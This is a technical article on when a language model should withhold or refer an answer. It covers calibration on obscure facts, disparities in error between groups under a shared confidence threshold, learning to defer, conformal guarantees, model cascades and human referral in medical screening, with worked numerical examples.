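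The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, each document states at most one fact, the world doesn't change, and the model writes without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues later extended the analysis to prompts. The most important assumption is regularity, which means that after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Real facts are rarely this arbitrary. A person's name, for example, gives some information about their nationality. Kalai and Vempala also prove bounds under weaker assumptions, but *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the equal-frequency assumption, the basic bound becomes trivial once the training text is large enough.

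Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on bigram models, which generate each item in a film record from the previous item alone. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows this smaller increase because miscalibration also rose.

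Errors on arbitrary facts are also hard for a trained signal to predict. A wrong answer about one official's birthday doesn't show whether the model has memorized another's. Training can make the signal flag all such questions because the model usually gets them wrong, but the signal will then also trigger referral for the few the model would get right.

### Confidence and popularity

If confidence fell along with accuracy as subjects became more obscure, a single confidence threshold would be enough to refer the obscure questions. PopQA, whose questions cover subjects that vary widely in popularity, is often used to test this. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports average PopQA results for several instruction-tuned models. The probability of the answer's tokens was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.41) but separated correct from incorrect answers well (AUROC 0.83). Stated confidence was worse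 on both measures (ECE 0.59, AUROC 0.65).

Recalibration can lower the overall expected calibration error (ECE). *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) used isotonic regression to reduce the ECE of stated confidence on PopQA from 0.618 to 0.029. But a model with a low ECE over all questions can still be overconfident on obscure ones and underconfident on popular ones.

Studies that separate inputs by popularity disagree about how much the signal suffers:

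- *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) tested whether confidence scores could identify a model's wrong recommendations. The best score's AUROC was 0.628 in the main test and 0.547 when the right item was an unpopular one. Two thirds of the 1,312 unpopular cases came from a single dataset.
- *SpanUQ* (2026) trained an estimator on a model's hidden states to judge parts of biographies. Its AUROC was 0.953 for people with over 100,000 Wikipedia page views a month and 0.937 for those with under 10,000. However, the researchers had balanced the test set by uncertainty. In the unbalanced training data, average uncertainty was three times as high for the obscure people.

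A model's answers about obscure subjects aren't always less accurate. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), 69% of GPT-5.4's statements about the least popular entities were right, compared with 62% for the most popular. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 37% and 48%. GPT-5.4 also covered less of what there was to know about obscure entities. It may have stated only the facts it was surer of, which would be a form of abstention.

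The answer's popularity matters as well as the subject's. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, who directed films, who sang songs and where basketball players were born. When the models were wrong, 40–70% of their answers were more popular than the right one, measured by how many Wikipedia language editions covered them. On basketball players, GPT-3.5 kept giving the same few famous cities, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. For films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer when Wikipedia articles mentioned it more often together with the subject of the question, so a confidence threshold would keep these mistakes. For basketball players, the link with confidence was weak or absent.

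Multiple-choice questions allow a more controlled test because researchers can change the wrong options without changing the question. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 22 open models. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 45% for unpopular choices to 3% for very popular ones. Much of that fall comes from the test's design, since in several versions every wrong option was more popular than the right one. The results for leading models from 2025 are more informative. When very popular wrong options replaced random ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.8% to 55.4%.

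A model's second and third choices may not reveal an error either. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers on PopQA to which models had given a probability of at least 0.95. For half of Mistral-7B's wrong answers in this group, the first token of the right answer ranked 42nd or lower.

### One threshold for two groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that withholding answers below a confidence threshold can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups, or even lowering one group's accuracy. They explain this using the margin, which is the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when its answer is wrong. With a threshold τ, the system keeps right answers with a margin of at least τ and wrong answers with a margin of at most −τ, and withholds the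 rest.

Suppose 90% of inputs come from a majority group whose margins are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The other 10% come from a minority group whose margins have the same distribution except that the mean is −0.5. Jones and colleagues measure confidence as half the log-odds of the predicted class, so a threshold of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 and a threshold of 2 to 0.98.

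| Threshold | Majority: answered | Majority: accuracy | Minority: answered | Minority: accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84.1% | 100% | 30.9% | 78.8% |
| 1 | 52.3% | 95.6% | 37.5% | 17.8% | 89.9% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 99.2% | 7.3% | 8.5% | 94.8% |

Most of the minority's confident answers are wrong, so each increase in the threshold removes a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. An operator who looked only at the last column would miss this and keep raising the threshold. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves that includes this one, a higher threshold raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy is above one half and lowers it if it is below.

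A group with accuracy above one half can still fall further behind the majority. If the minority's curve had a mean of 0.4, a threshold of 1 would raise its accuracy from 66% to 77%, but its error rate would go from about twice the majority's to about five times the majority's.

Jones and colleagues tested models on three image datasets and two text datasets, all chosen because models learn misleading shortcuts on them. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy was below 50% and fell further as the threshold rose.

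The text models in that study were small classifiers that predate the current generation of language models. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem with Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on multiple-choice questions. The researchers set one threshold to keep the error rate below 10%. When the mix of groups changed, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials. This supports the concern about a single threshold but isn't a full replication, because the groups were subject areas and difficulty levels, not kinds of people, and the main measure was how often the error rate exceeded the limit.

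The system can also withhold answers from some groups more often than others. At a threshold of 1 in the table, it withholds 62% of the minority's answers and 48% of the majority's. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can increase existing disparities. If the receiver is a person with a long queue, the minority will wait more often, and the answers it gets immediately will be worse.

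### How many cases a check needs

An operator may want to show that a group's error rate is below some limit. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent accepted cases (those the model answers itself) is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 accepted cases with no errors. If the group makes up 1% of inputs, the operator needs about 30,000 inputs to find those 300 cases, provided the model answers every input from the group. If the threshold keeps only half of the group's answers, the operator needs about 60,000.

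These numbers are optimistic, because a single error raises the requirement from about 300 cases to about 475. Even a group with a true error rate of 0.5%, well below the limit, would get through 300 cases without an error only 22% of the time. Checking several groups at once also makes it more likely that a group above the limit will pass by chance. A standard correction for 20 groups raises the requirement to about 600 error-free cases per group.

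The same calculation applies to rare but serious errors. If a wrong dose is 999 times as bad as a right one is good, Chow's rule gives a confidence threshold of 0.999. An operator would need about 3,000 error-free answers above that threshold to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. All 3,000 would have to answer questions where a dosing error is possible, so a general test with a few dosing questions would not be enough.

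An overall AUROC is no substitute for these checks. Suppose the signal has an AUROC of 0.90 on 99% of inputs and ranks answers at chance level in a group that makes up the other 1%. Assume that the group has the same accuracy and the same overall spread of confidence as the rest. If we draw a right and a wrong answer at random, both come from the majority 98.01% of the time, one comes from each group 1.98% of the time, and both come from the small group 0.01% of the time. The mixed pairs have an AUROC of 0.70, halfway between 0.90 and chance, so the overall value is

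0.9801 × 0.90 + 0.0198 × 0.70 + 0.0001 × 0.50 = 0.896

The signal is useless for the group, but the AUROC has dropped by only 0.004. With 1,000 test questions, chance variation would typically change it by more than twice as much. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) similarly argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that common evaluation practices obscure how models behave on rare cases.

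### Group-specific thresholds

The most direct remedy is to give each group its own threshold. This requires an adjustable confidence score and enough labelled cases from every group. Salem and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 30 cases, because even 30 error-free answers are barely enough to show an error rate below 10%.

Their method arranges groups in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within a subject. It first tries the threshold for the most specific group and falls back on a broader one if that threshold is unavailable or rejects the answer. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B stayed within the limit in all 500 trials. By the 3/n rule, this result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. However, the share of questions the models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On MMLU-Pro,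 Qwen3-4B withheld every answer, and Llama still exceeded the limit slightly.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can't correct a poor ranking. For the minority in the table, accuracy peaks at 30.9%, at a threshold of 0, so the only safe choice is to refer the whole group.

The operator also has to know which group each input belongs to. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the groups were defined partly by the right answer. One important group in their X-ray data was patients with fluid around the lung but no chest tube or other device. The model had learned to associate such devices with the fluid, so it often missed the fluid in these patients. An operator can set a separate threshold for all X-rays without a device, but not for only those that show fluid, because detecting the fluid is the model's task.

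### Oversampling and targeted collection

A developer can try to improve the model on small groups before setting any threshold. Jones and colleagues trained models with group DRO, which minimizes the loss on whichever group is doing worst. This made accuracy more similar across groups, and raising the threshold then improved accuracy for the worst groups too. The method needs group labels only during training.

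Oversampling, which repeats the rare examples in training, is cheaper but adds no information. If the model gets ten labelled cases right, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, even if those cases are repeated 100 times. Repeating mainly the wrong answers also makes the model's reported confidence too low, just as dropping some of them makes Self-REF's score too high.

Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples still cut the rate of false statements by up to 40% in Miao and Kearns's experiments, with clear reductions in six of eight settings. The repetition worked by adding miscalibration, which concentrated the model's probability on facts it had learned well. This helps when a model writes freely, but it doesn't teach the model facts it lacks.

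Ni and colleagues instead gave the confidence estimator the popularity of the subject and answer and how often the two appeared together. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050. Some of this gain may come from ordinary recalibration, which can lower confidence in right answers too.

For rare facts, the choice of receiver may matter more than the threshold. A larger model trained on the same text has also seen a fact only once if it appears once in that text, although the larger model may be better at memorizing it. Kalai and Vempala suggest consulting a database of facts, which can help even if it contains only facts from the training text.

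Targeted collection is the best remedy for a group that the operator can recognize in advance. By picking out the group's inputs before labelling, the operator can grade 300 answers instead of 30,000. The operator still has to wait for 30,000 inputs to arrive or find the cases elsewhere, for example in another hospital's records. Cases found elsewhere or written for the purpose may be easier or harder than the group's real inputs, and the 3/n bound holds only if the graded cases are a random sample of those real inputs.

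## Using the signal to refer cases

Whether referral improves the final answers also depends on what the receiver does with the referred questions. In the example of 1,000 questions, the model gets 800 right, and the signal leads to the referral of 120 wrong answers and 80 right ones. A strong receiver might correct 70% of the wrong answers and make 5% of the right ones wrong. That adds 84 right answers and loses 4, for a total of 880. A weak receiver who corrects 10% and makes 20% wrong adds 12 and loses 16, for a total of 796.

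Let f be the share of referred errors that the receiver corrects, and s the share of referred right answers that the receiver changes to wrong ones. Referral raises the total number of right answers when 120f is greater than 80s. This condition gets harder to meet as the model improves. In the earlier case of a better model with 20 mistakes, the signal refers 12 wrong answers and 98 right ones. The strong receiver gains three or four right answers from these 110 referrals, compared with 80 from 200, and the weak receiver loses about 18.

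### The optimal referral rule

Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the best possible rule for referring inputs from one fixed model to another. Let η₁ be the probability that the first model answers a given input correctly, η₂ the same probability for the receiver, and k the cost of a referral, measured in errors. Keeping the answer has an expected cost of 1 − η₁, and referring it costs 1 − η₂ + k. Referral is therefore better exactly when

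η₂ − η₁ > k.

If the operator has a limit on the number of referrals instead of a price for each, the best choice is to refer the inputs with the largest positive differences, up to the limit. The harm from a wrong decision equals the gap between the difference and k, so mistakes on borderline inputs matter little.

Chow's rule is the special case in which the receiver is always right (η₂ = 1), so the first model refers an input when η₁ is below 1 − k. The first model's confidence is also enough if the receiver is equally accurate on every input, even if that accuracy is only 80%. More generally, confidence gives the right order whenever ranking inputs by η₁ gives the same order as ranking them by η₁ − η₂. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three settings where confidence can fall short: specialist receivers, noisy labels and distribution shift.

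Suppose the receiver specializes in dogs. A photograph of a bird has η₁ = 0.4 and η₂ = 0.1, and a photograph of a dog has η₁ = 0.6 and η₂ = 0.95. Referring cases by the first model's confidence alone would send the bird first, which lowers the chance of a right answer by 0.3, although referring the dog would raise it by 0.35. In the experiment, the first model was trained on all the ImageNet classes, while the receiver was trained on every dog image but only 4% or 2% of the other images. Using only the first model's confidence worked clearly worse than comparing the confidence of both models. When the receiver had seen all the images, the two rules worked about equally well.

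When labels are noisy, both models may perform at chance on the same inputs. The first model refers these inputs because its confidence is low, but the second model does no better, so its computation is wasted. One experiment created this situation by giving random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's classes.

To create a distribution shift, they trained both models on data with 500 images of some classes and 50 of others, then tested them on equal numbers of images from each class. The larger model did better on the rare classes, so the most useful referrals were images of those classes. The first model's confidence did not reliably identify them.

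Consulting the receiver on every input to compute η₂ would defeat the purpose of having two models, so Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict it. For each held-out image, the target was 1 if only the receiver was right, −1 if only the first model was right, and 0 otherwise. The network's only input was the first model's output probabilities. Rules of this kind outperformed confidence-based referral in all three settings, but the network could memorize its training images and do worse on new ones. The experiments used image classifiers from 2023. If the receiver were a human, that person would have to answer every held-out case to provide the targets.

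### Learning to defer

Learning to defer trains the first model and the referral decision together, so the model can concentrate on inputs that the receiver handles badly. The method requires the receiver's answers to the training examples.

An influential version by Mozannar and Sontag, from 2020, treats referral as an additional class. The model gives a probability to each ordinary class and a probability p_ref to "refer", and a softmax makes them all add up to 1. The loss for one example is

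−ln p(right class) − ln p_ref,

where the second term counts only if the receiver got that example right.

Let e be the receiver's chance of being right on some kind of input, and let η_j be the probability that class j is the right one. The average loss is then −Σ η_j ln p_j − e ln p_ref. The weights η_j add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to 1 + e. The loss is lowest when each probability equals its weight divided by that total:

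p_j = η_j/(1 + e) and p_ref = e/(1 + e).

The system refers an input when p_ref is at least as high as every class probability, which means e is at least as high as the largest η_j. This rule is optimal when referrals carry no penalty.

An operator who wants to know e itself may get an estimate that isn't a valid probability. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) rearranges the formula to get e = p_ref/(1 − p_ref). At the minimum of the loss, p_ref never exceeds 0.5, but the softmax doesn't enforce that limit, and real training doesn't reach the minimum exactly. The estimate of e is 0.82 for p_ref = 0.45, but it rises to 1.5 for p_ref = 0.6.

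They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated receiver who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images, and even after they capped those values at 1, the ECE was 0.076. Their alternative uses a separate yes/no output for whether the receiver will be right. Its estimate always lies between 0 and 1, and its ECE was 0.030.

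A system that only compares p_ref with the class probabilities can still refer the right inputs. But if each referral has a cost, the operator has to compare that cost with the difference between e and the model's chance of being right, so an inflated e sends too many cases to the receiver.

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) shows that the error can also spread when there are several receivers. Suppose two receivers are right 80% and 60% of the time. Their ideal referral probabilities are 0.33 and 0.25, and dividing each by 1 minus their sum recovers the accuracies, 0.80 and 0.60. If training gives the better receiver 0.40 instead of 0.33, the accuracy estimates become 1.14 and 0.71. The weaker receiver's estimate rises even though its own referral probability hasn't changed. Separate yes/no outputs avoid this in theory, but the researchers found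 trade-offs in practice.

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traced the fault to the symmetry of the loss rather than to the softmax. A symmetric loss treats referral like any other class. The paper's asymmetric loss keeps the softmax and gives valid estimates.

### From costs to a threshold

Chow's rule gives every withheld answer the same score. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, let that score depend on whether the output was right, in a rule for software agents that decide whether to carry out a command. Let A and B be the values of acting on a right output and on a wrong one, and C and D the values of withholding a right output and a wrong one. Acting is better when calibrated confidence is above

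τ = (D − B)/((A − C) + (D − B)).

If withholding scores 0 either way, this is Chow's rule again.

In referral, C and D depend on the receiver. Suppose that a right final answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ, and each referral costs k points. Referring a wrong answer then gains f(1 + λ) − k on average, and referring a right one loses s(1 + λ) + k. The threshold is

τ = (f(1 + λ) − k)/((f + s)(1 + λ)).

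For λ = 4 and k = 0.5, the threshold for the strong receiver is 3/3.75 = 0.8, which coincidentally equals Chow's threshold for the same penalty. It would be 0.93 if referrals were free. For the weak receiver, the threshold is 0, so the model should answer everything itself. Even if referrals were free, that threshold would be only 0.33.

The formula assumes that f and s are the same at every level of confidence. But the receiver may also struggle most with the questions the model is least confident about, so it is safer to test different thresholds on graded questions that the receiver has also answered. The table shows this test on 1,000 held-out questions with the strong receiver and the same costs, but the confidence scores are invented.

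| Refer answers below | Referred | Wrong answers among them | Right after referral | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 0 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 75 | 851 | 206 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 120 | 880 | 300 |
| 0.85 | 350 | 160 | 903 | 338 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 188 | 911 | 255 |
| Refer everything | 1,000 | 200 | 900 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.95 gives the most right answers, but 0.85 gives the best score. Moving from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 250 referrals for eight or nine more right answers. If the receiver can handle only 200 questions in every 1,000, the operator has to use 0.70, which gives a score of 300. Capacity for another 150 referrals would raise the score by about 38 points, which the operator can compare with the cost of hiring more reviewers.

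When the receiver is a model, money usually limits how many cases it can take. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the average cost per question as the cost of the small model plus the cost of the large model times the share of questions referred. If the large model costs 20 times as much as the small one and the budget per question is five times the small model's cost, the system can refer 20% of the questions. The operator then sets the confidence threshold so that 20% of held-out answers fall below it.

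### When the error rate doubles

Suppose the operator chooses 0.70, and users then start asking harder questions, so that the model gets 400 of every 1,000 wrong. The consequences depend on how many of the additional errors the signal flags. It may still flag 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Or the model may be as confident in the additional errors as it was when it got such questions right, so that the signal flags only 10% of them.

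| Per 1,000 questions | Before | New errors recognized | New errors look like right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Referred | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Wrong answers among those referred | 120 | 240 | 140 |
| Wrong answers the model keeps | 80 | 160 | 260 |
| Error rate among answers it keeps | 10% | 23% | 32.5% |
| Right after referral, strong receiver | 880 | 765 | 695 |

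If the signal detects the new errors, the number of referrals rises by half and exceeds the receiver's capacity. If the receiver takes a random 200 of the 300 and users get the model's answers to the rest, the total is about 710 instead of 765. The operator would now have reason to raise the threshold and refer even more answers, although the receiver has no room for them. Answers with a confidence between 0.85 and 0.95 were right 89% of the time before but are now right only 75% of the time, which is below the break-even point of 80%.

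If the new errors look like right answers, the number of referrals doesn't change. An operator who watches only the length of the queue won't notice that the error rate among answers sent directly to users has risen from 10% to about 33%. That increase is large enough that regularly checking a random sample of those answers would reveal it quickly.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. The operator picks a limit α on the share of all questions to which the model gives a wrong answer, and grades n held-out questions. The threshold is the lowest one for which

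(wrong answers kept + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With a threshold of 0.70, 80 of 1,000 questions get a wrong answer from the model without referral. Adding one to each count gives 81/1,001, or 8.1%. For α = 8.1%, the guarantee is that a new question has at most an 8.1% chance of getting a wrong answer from the model.

The guarantee assumes that the held-out questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 1,001 questions was equally likely. The added 1 counts the new question as a mistake in advance, so the threshold is at least as strict as the one the operator would choose after seeing all 1,001 outcomes. The latter threshold would keep wrong answers on at most 8.1% of the 1,001 questions. Because the new question is equally likely to be any of them, its chance of getting a wrong answer is at most 8.1%. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the confidence score,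 but with a poor score the model has to refer more questions to meet the limit.

The limit applies to all questions, including the referred ones. The error rate among the 800 questions the model answers itself is still 10%.

The guarantee also covers only the average. Suppose 90% of questions come from a group where the model gives wrong answers 5% of the time, and the other 10% come from a group where it does so 35% of the time. The average is 8%, so the system meets the limit, but users in the smaller group get wrong answers seven times as often. Separate thresholds would give each group its own guarantee, though still only on average within the group. A guarantee for every individual input would need stronger assumptions, because operators rarely have more than one graded answer to the same question.

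A doubled error rate breaks the assumption of exchangeability. In the two cases above, the model answers 16% and 26% of all questions incorrectly, although the operator set a limit of 8.1%.

Free text adds another difficulty because someone has to decide whether the model's answer matches the reference. Researchers usually compute a similarity score and count the two answers as the same when it exceeds a cut-off. Conformal methods can also set this cut-off, with a guarantee on how often the matching decision is right. The guarantee again holds on average, and it requires some pairs of answers that people have compared by hand.

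### Tests of referral between models

Gupta and colleagues tested referral between two sizes of FLAN-T5, an older family of language models, and found that the usual confidence scores depend on the length of the answer. If the score is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, too many long answers are referred. For example, an answer of 40 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each scores −2.05, lower than an answer of two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, which scores −1.39. Averaging the log-probabilities instead leads to too many referrals of short answers. Scores based on a quantile of the token probabilities, such as the lowest one, could do better, but the best quantile differed between tasks. A rule trained on several quantiles was the most consistent.

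*Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* (Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test from Amazon, in which language models filled in product details such as colour or weight. For each detail, the model gave a value or abstained, and abstaining was correct when the product information didn't support any value. The first model was Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on about 9 million examples, and the receiver was Qwen3-235B, a general model from the same family. The test set had about 408,000 examples labelled by human annotators.

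The table gives percentages, except for cost, which is relative to the small model. The last column is calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures and counts both correct values and correct abstentions.

| Policy | Referred | Cost | Values: precision | Values: recall | Abstentions: precision | Abstentions: recall | All outputs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0 | 1.0 | 79.1 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 79.7 |
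| Large model alone | 100 | 19.8 | 75.5 | 67.7 | 38.8 | 57.6 | 65.9 |
| One threshold for all outputs | 28.4 | 6.3 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 59.8 | 47.5 | 78.2 |
| One threshold for values, abstentions kept | 26.4 | 6.0 | 81.7 | 84.7 | 60.1 | 49.8 | 78.5 |
| Thresholds by type of detail, abstentions kept | 19.3 | 4.6 | 81.5 | 86.2 | 64.5 | 46.9 | 79.3 |
| The same with fewer referrals | 10.9 | – | 80.9 | 88.1 | 71.7 | 41.9 | 79.9 |

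Mansoori and colleagues consider the policy with 19.3% referrals the best, because it nearly matches the highest precision on values with fewer referrals. It refers low-confidence values and keeps all the small model's abstentions. Of those abstentions, 88% were correct, so most would not have needed referral. Confidence was also slightly worse at identifying wrong abstentions than wrong values (AUROC 0.72 versus 0.74).

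Keeping the abstentions lowered the share of referrals only from 28.4% to 26.4%. The larger drop, to 19.3%, came with separate thresholds for each type of detail. At one setting, a single threshold would refer 14.5% of yes/no values but 48.3% of text values. The separate thresholds had a target of about 20% referrals for each type, so part of the drop reflects that choice.

The last column shows that the effect of referral depends heavily on the receiver. The large model was much less accurate than the fine-tuned small one, and the recommended policy slightly lowered the share of right outputs, from 79.7% to 79.3%. With only 10.9% of cases referred, the share rose to 79.9%. On the additional cases that the recommended policy referred, the large model must have been right about eight percentage points less often than the small one. The least confident values were worth referring, but the next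 least confident were not, as the optimal rule predicts when η₂ falls below η₁.

Referral mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Wrong values fell from 19.6% to 16.2% of all cases, while needless abstentions rose from 0.7% to 4.5%. This is an improvement only if a wrong value does enough more harm than a missing one to justify the cost of the large model. The researchers used a language model to judge whether differently worded values were equivalent, and didn't check its judgements against people's.

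A referral can also include a reason, which helps when there are several possible receivers. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, tested this in Shopify's assistant for merchants, where a coordinating model passes requests to smaller specialized models. They trained the smaller models to report when a request was ambiguous, lacked information, needed a function they didn't have, or belonged with another model. The coordinator could then ask the user or choose a different model.

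The specialized model's share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Correct abstentions count as correct responses, and 11.9% of the 4,000 test requests called for abstention, so better abstention alone could account for the whole 10.4-point gain. The share of correct responses doesn't measure how often the coordinator then resolved the requests that called for abstention. A language model graded part of each response and agreed with human experts in 88.3% of cases.

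### Tests of referral to people

Some of the most developed tests of referral to people come from breast cancer screening, although they use image classifiers instead of language models. In routine double reading, two people examine each mammogram. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* models workflows in which an AI system replaces the second reader on some cases and leaves the others to two people. One workflow would have reduced reading work by 44% and missed one cancer that routine reading found. A more cautious workflow would have reduced reading work by 37%, missed none of the cancers that routine reading found, and called back 12.2% fewer women for further tests.

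A saving of 44% means about 88% of the mammograms had only one human reader, if we ignore the extra work when readers disagree. The difference between one missed cancer and none is too small to show which workflow is safer. Even with no misses among 100 cancers, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%. These savings are also modelled estimates. In the workflow the study ran live, the AI system added a reading, which found more cancers but increased the workload by 6%.

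*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* points out that models of this kind can't fully predict how people will respond once they know the system's opinion. The study therefore tested the system with 22 readers, including the step where they settle disagreements. Replacing the second reader with the system was no worse than using two people by the study's criteria for sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy women cleared). Of the 21 readers who answered a survey, only five trusted the system more than "somewhat", and 12 said it flagged too many calcifications. Readers with little trust may overrule a correct warning, which lowers f.

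A nationwide programme shows how hard it is to measure this outside an experiment. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the system marked some examinations as normal, made no confident prediction for others, and triggered a "safety net" warning for some that it considered suspicious. Radiologists could reject the warnings, but it was not known at publication whether they were right to do so, because this required follow-up after two to three years. The study also didn't directly measure the reduction in workload, though radiologists spent less time on examinations marked as normal.

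The reduction in workload can vary greatly between centres. In *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway*, a system read the scans it was most certain about and left the rest to radiologists. In the simulation, this reduced the radiologists' work by 20% at one centre, 10% at another and zero at a third, with a risk of additional biopsies.

A model can be accurate on the cases it keeps and still miss dangerous ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a classifier on images of the digestive tract with a different resolution from its training images. Accuracy was 68.3% on all images and 85.2% on the quarter it was most confident about, but in that quarter it found only 61.1% of the abnormal images. Together with its specificity of 98.5%, this implies that about 18% of the images it confidently labelled normal were abnormal.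 Experts still had to review the other three quarters of the images, so the classifier reduced their workload only modestly. When the test images were a random sample of the same data, accuracy on the most confident quarter was 100%, so that test would not have warned an operator about the misses.

The person who receives a case may also be no better than the model. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with two intensive-care clinicians at predicting which patients would lose blood supply to part of the brain after a burst aneurysm. The model's stated confidence was a poor signal of error, averaging about 74 out of 100 for right predictions and 73 for wrong ones. About a quarter of the predictions it made with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong.

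Yet referring patients to the clinicians might not have caught the most serious errors, which were low-risk ratings for patients who went on to develop the complication. The model gave 11.7%, 5.0% and 3.3% of these patients a low-risk rating at the three stages of the illness, compared with 11.7–15.0% for one clinician and 16.7–23.3% for the other. The model did better partly because it was more cautious. It rated 21.8% of cases as low risk, compared with about 40% for the clinicians, so it also raised more false alarms.

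On some routine tasks, a large model is more accurate than a single human reviewer. *Beyond human gold standards* found that models with 70 billion parameters did better than a single reviewer at extracting sample sizes and identifying drug studies from research abstracts, but slightly worse than the study's human gold standard. The study also had several models answer and accepted only results on which enough of them agreed. As the required agreement increased, accuracy rose to nearly 100%, but more abstracts remained unresolved. Before referring those abstracts to human reviewers, an operator would have to measure the reviewers' accuracy on them, because the reviewers' average over all abstracts includes the easy ones that the models had already settled.
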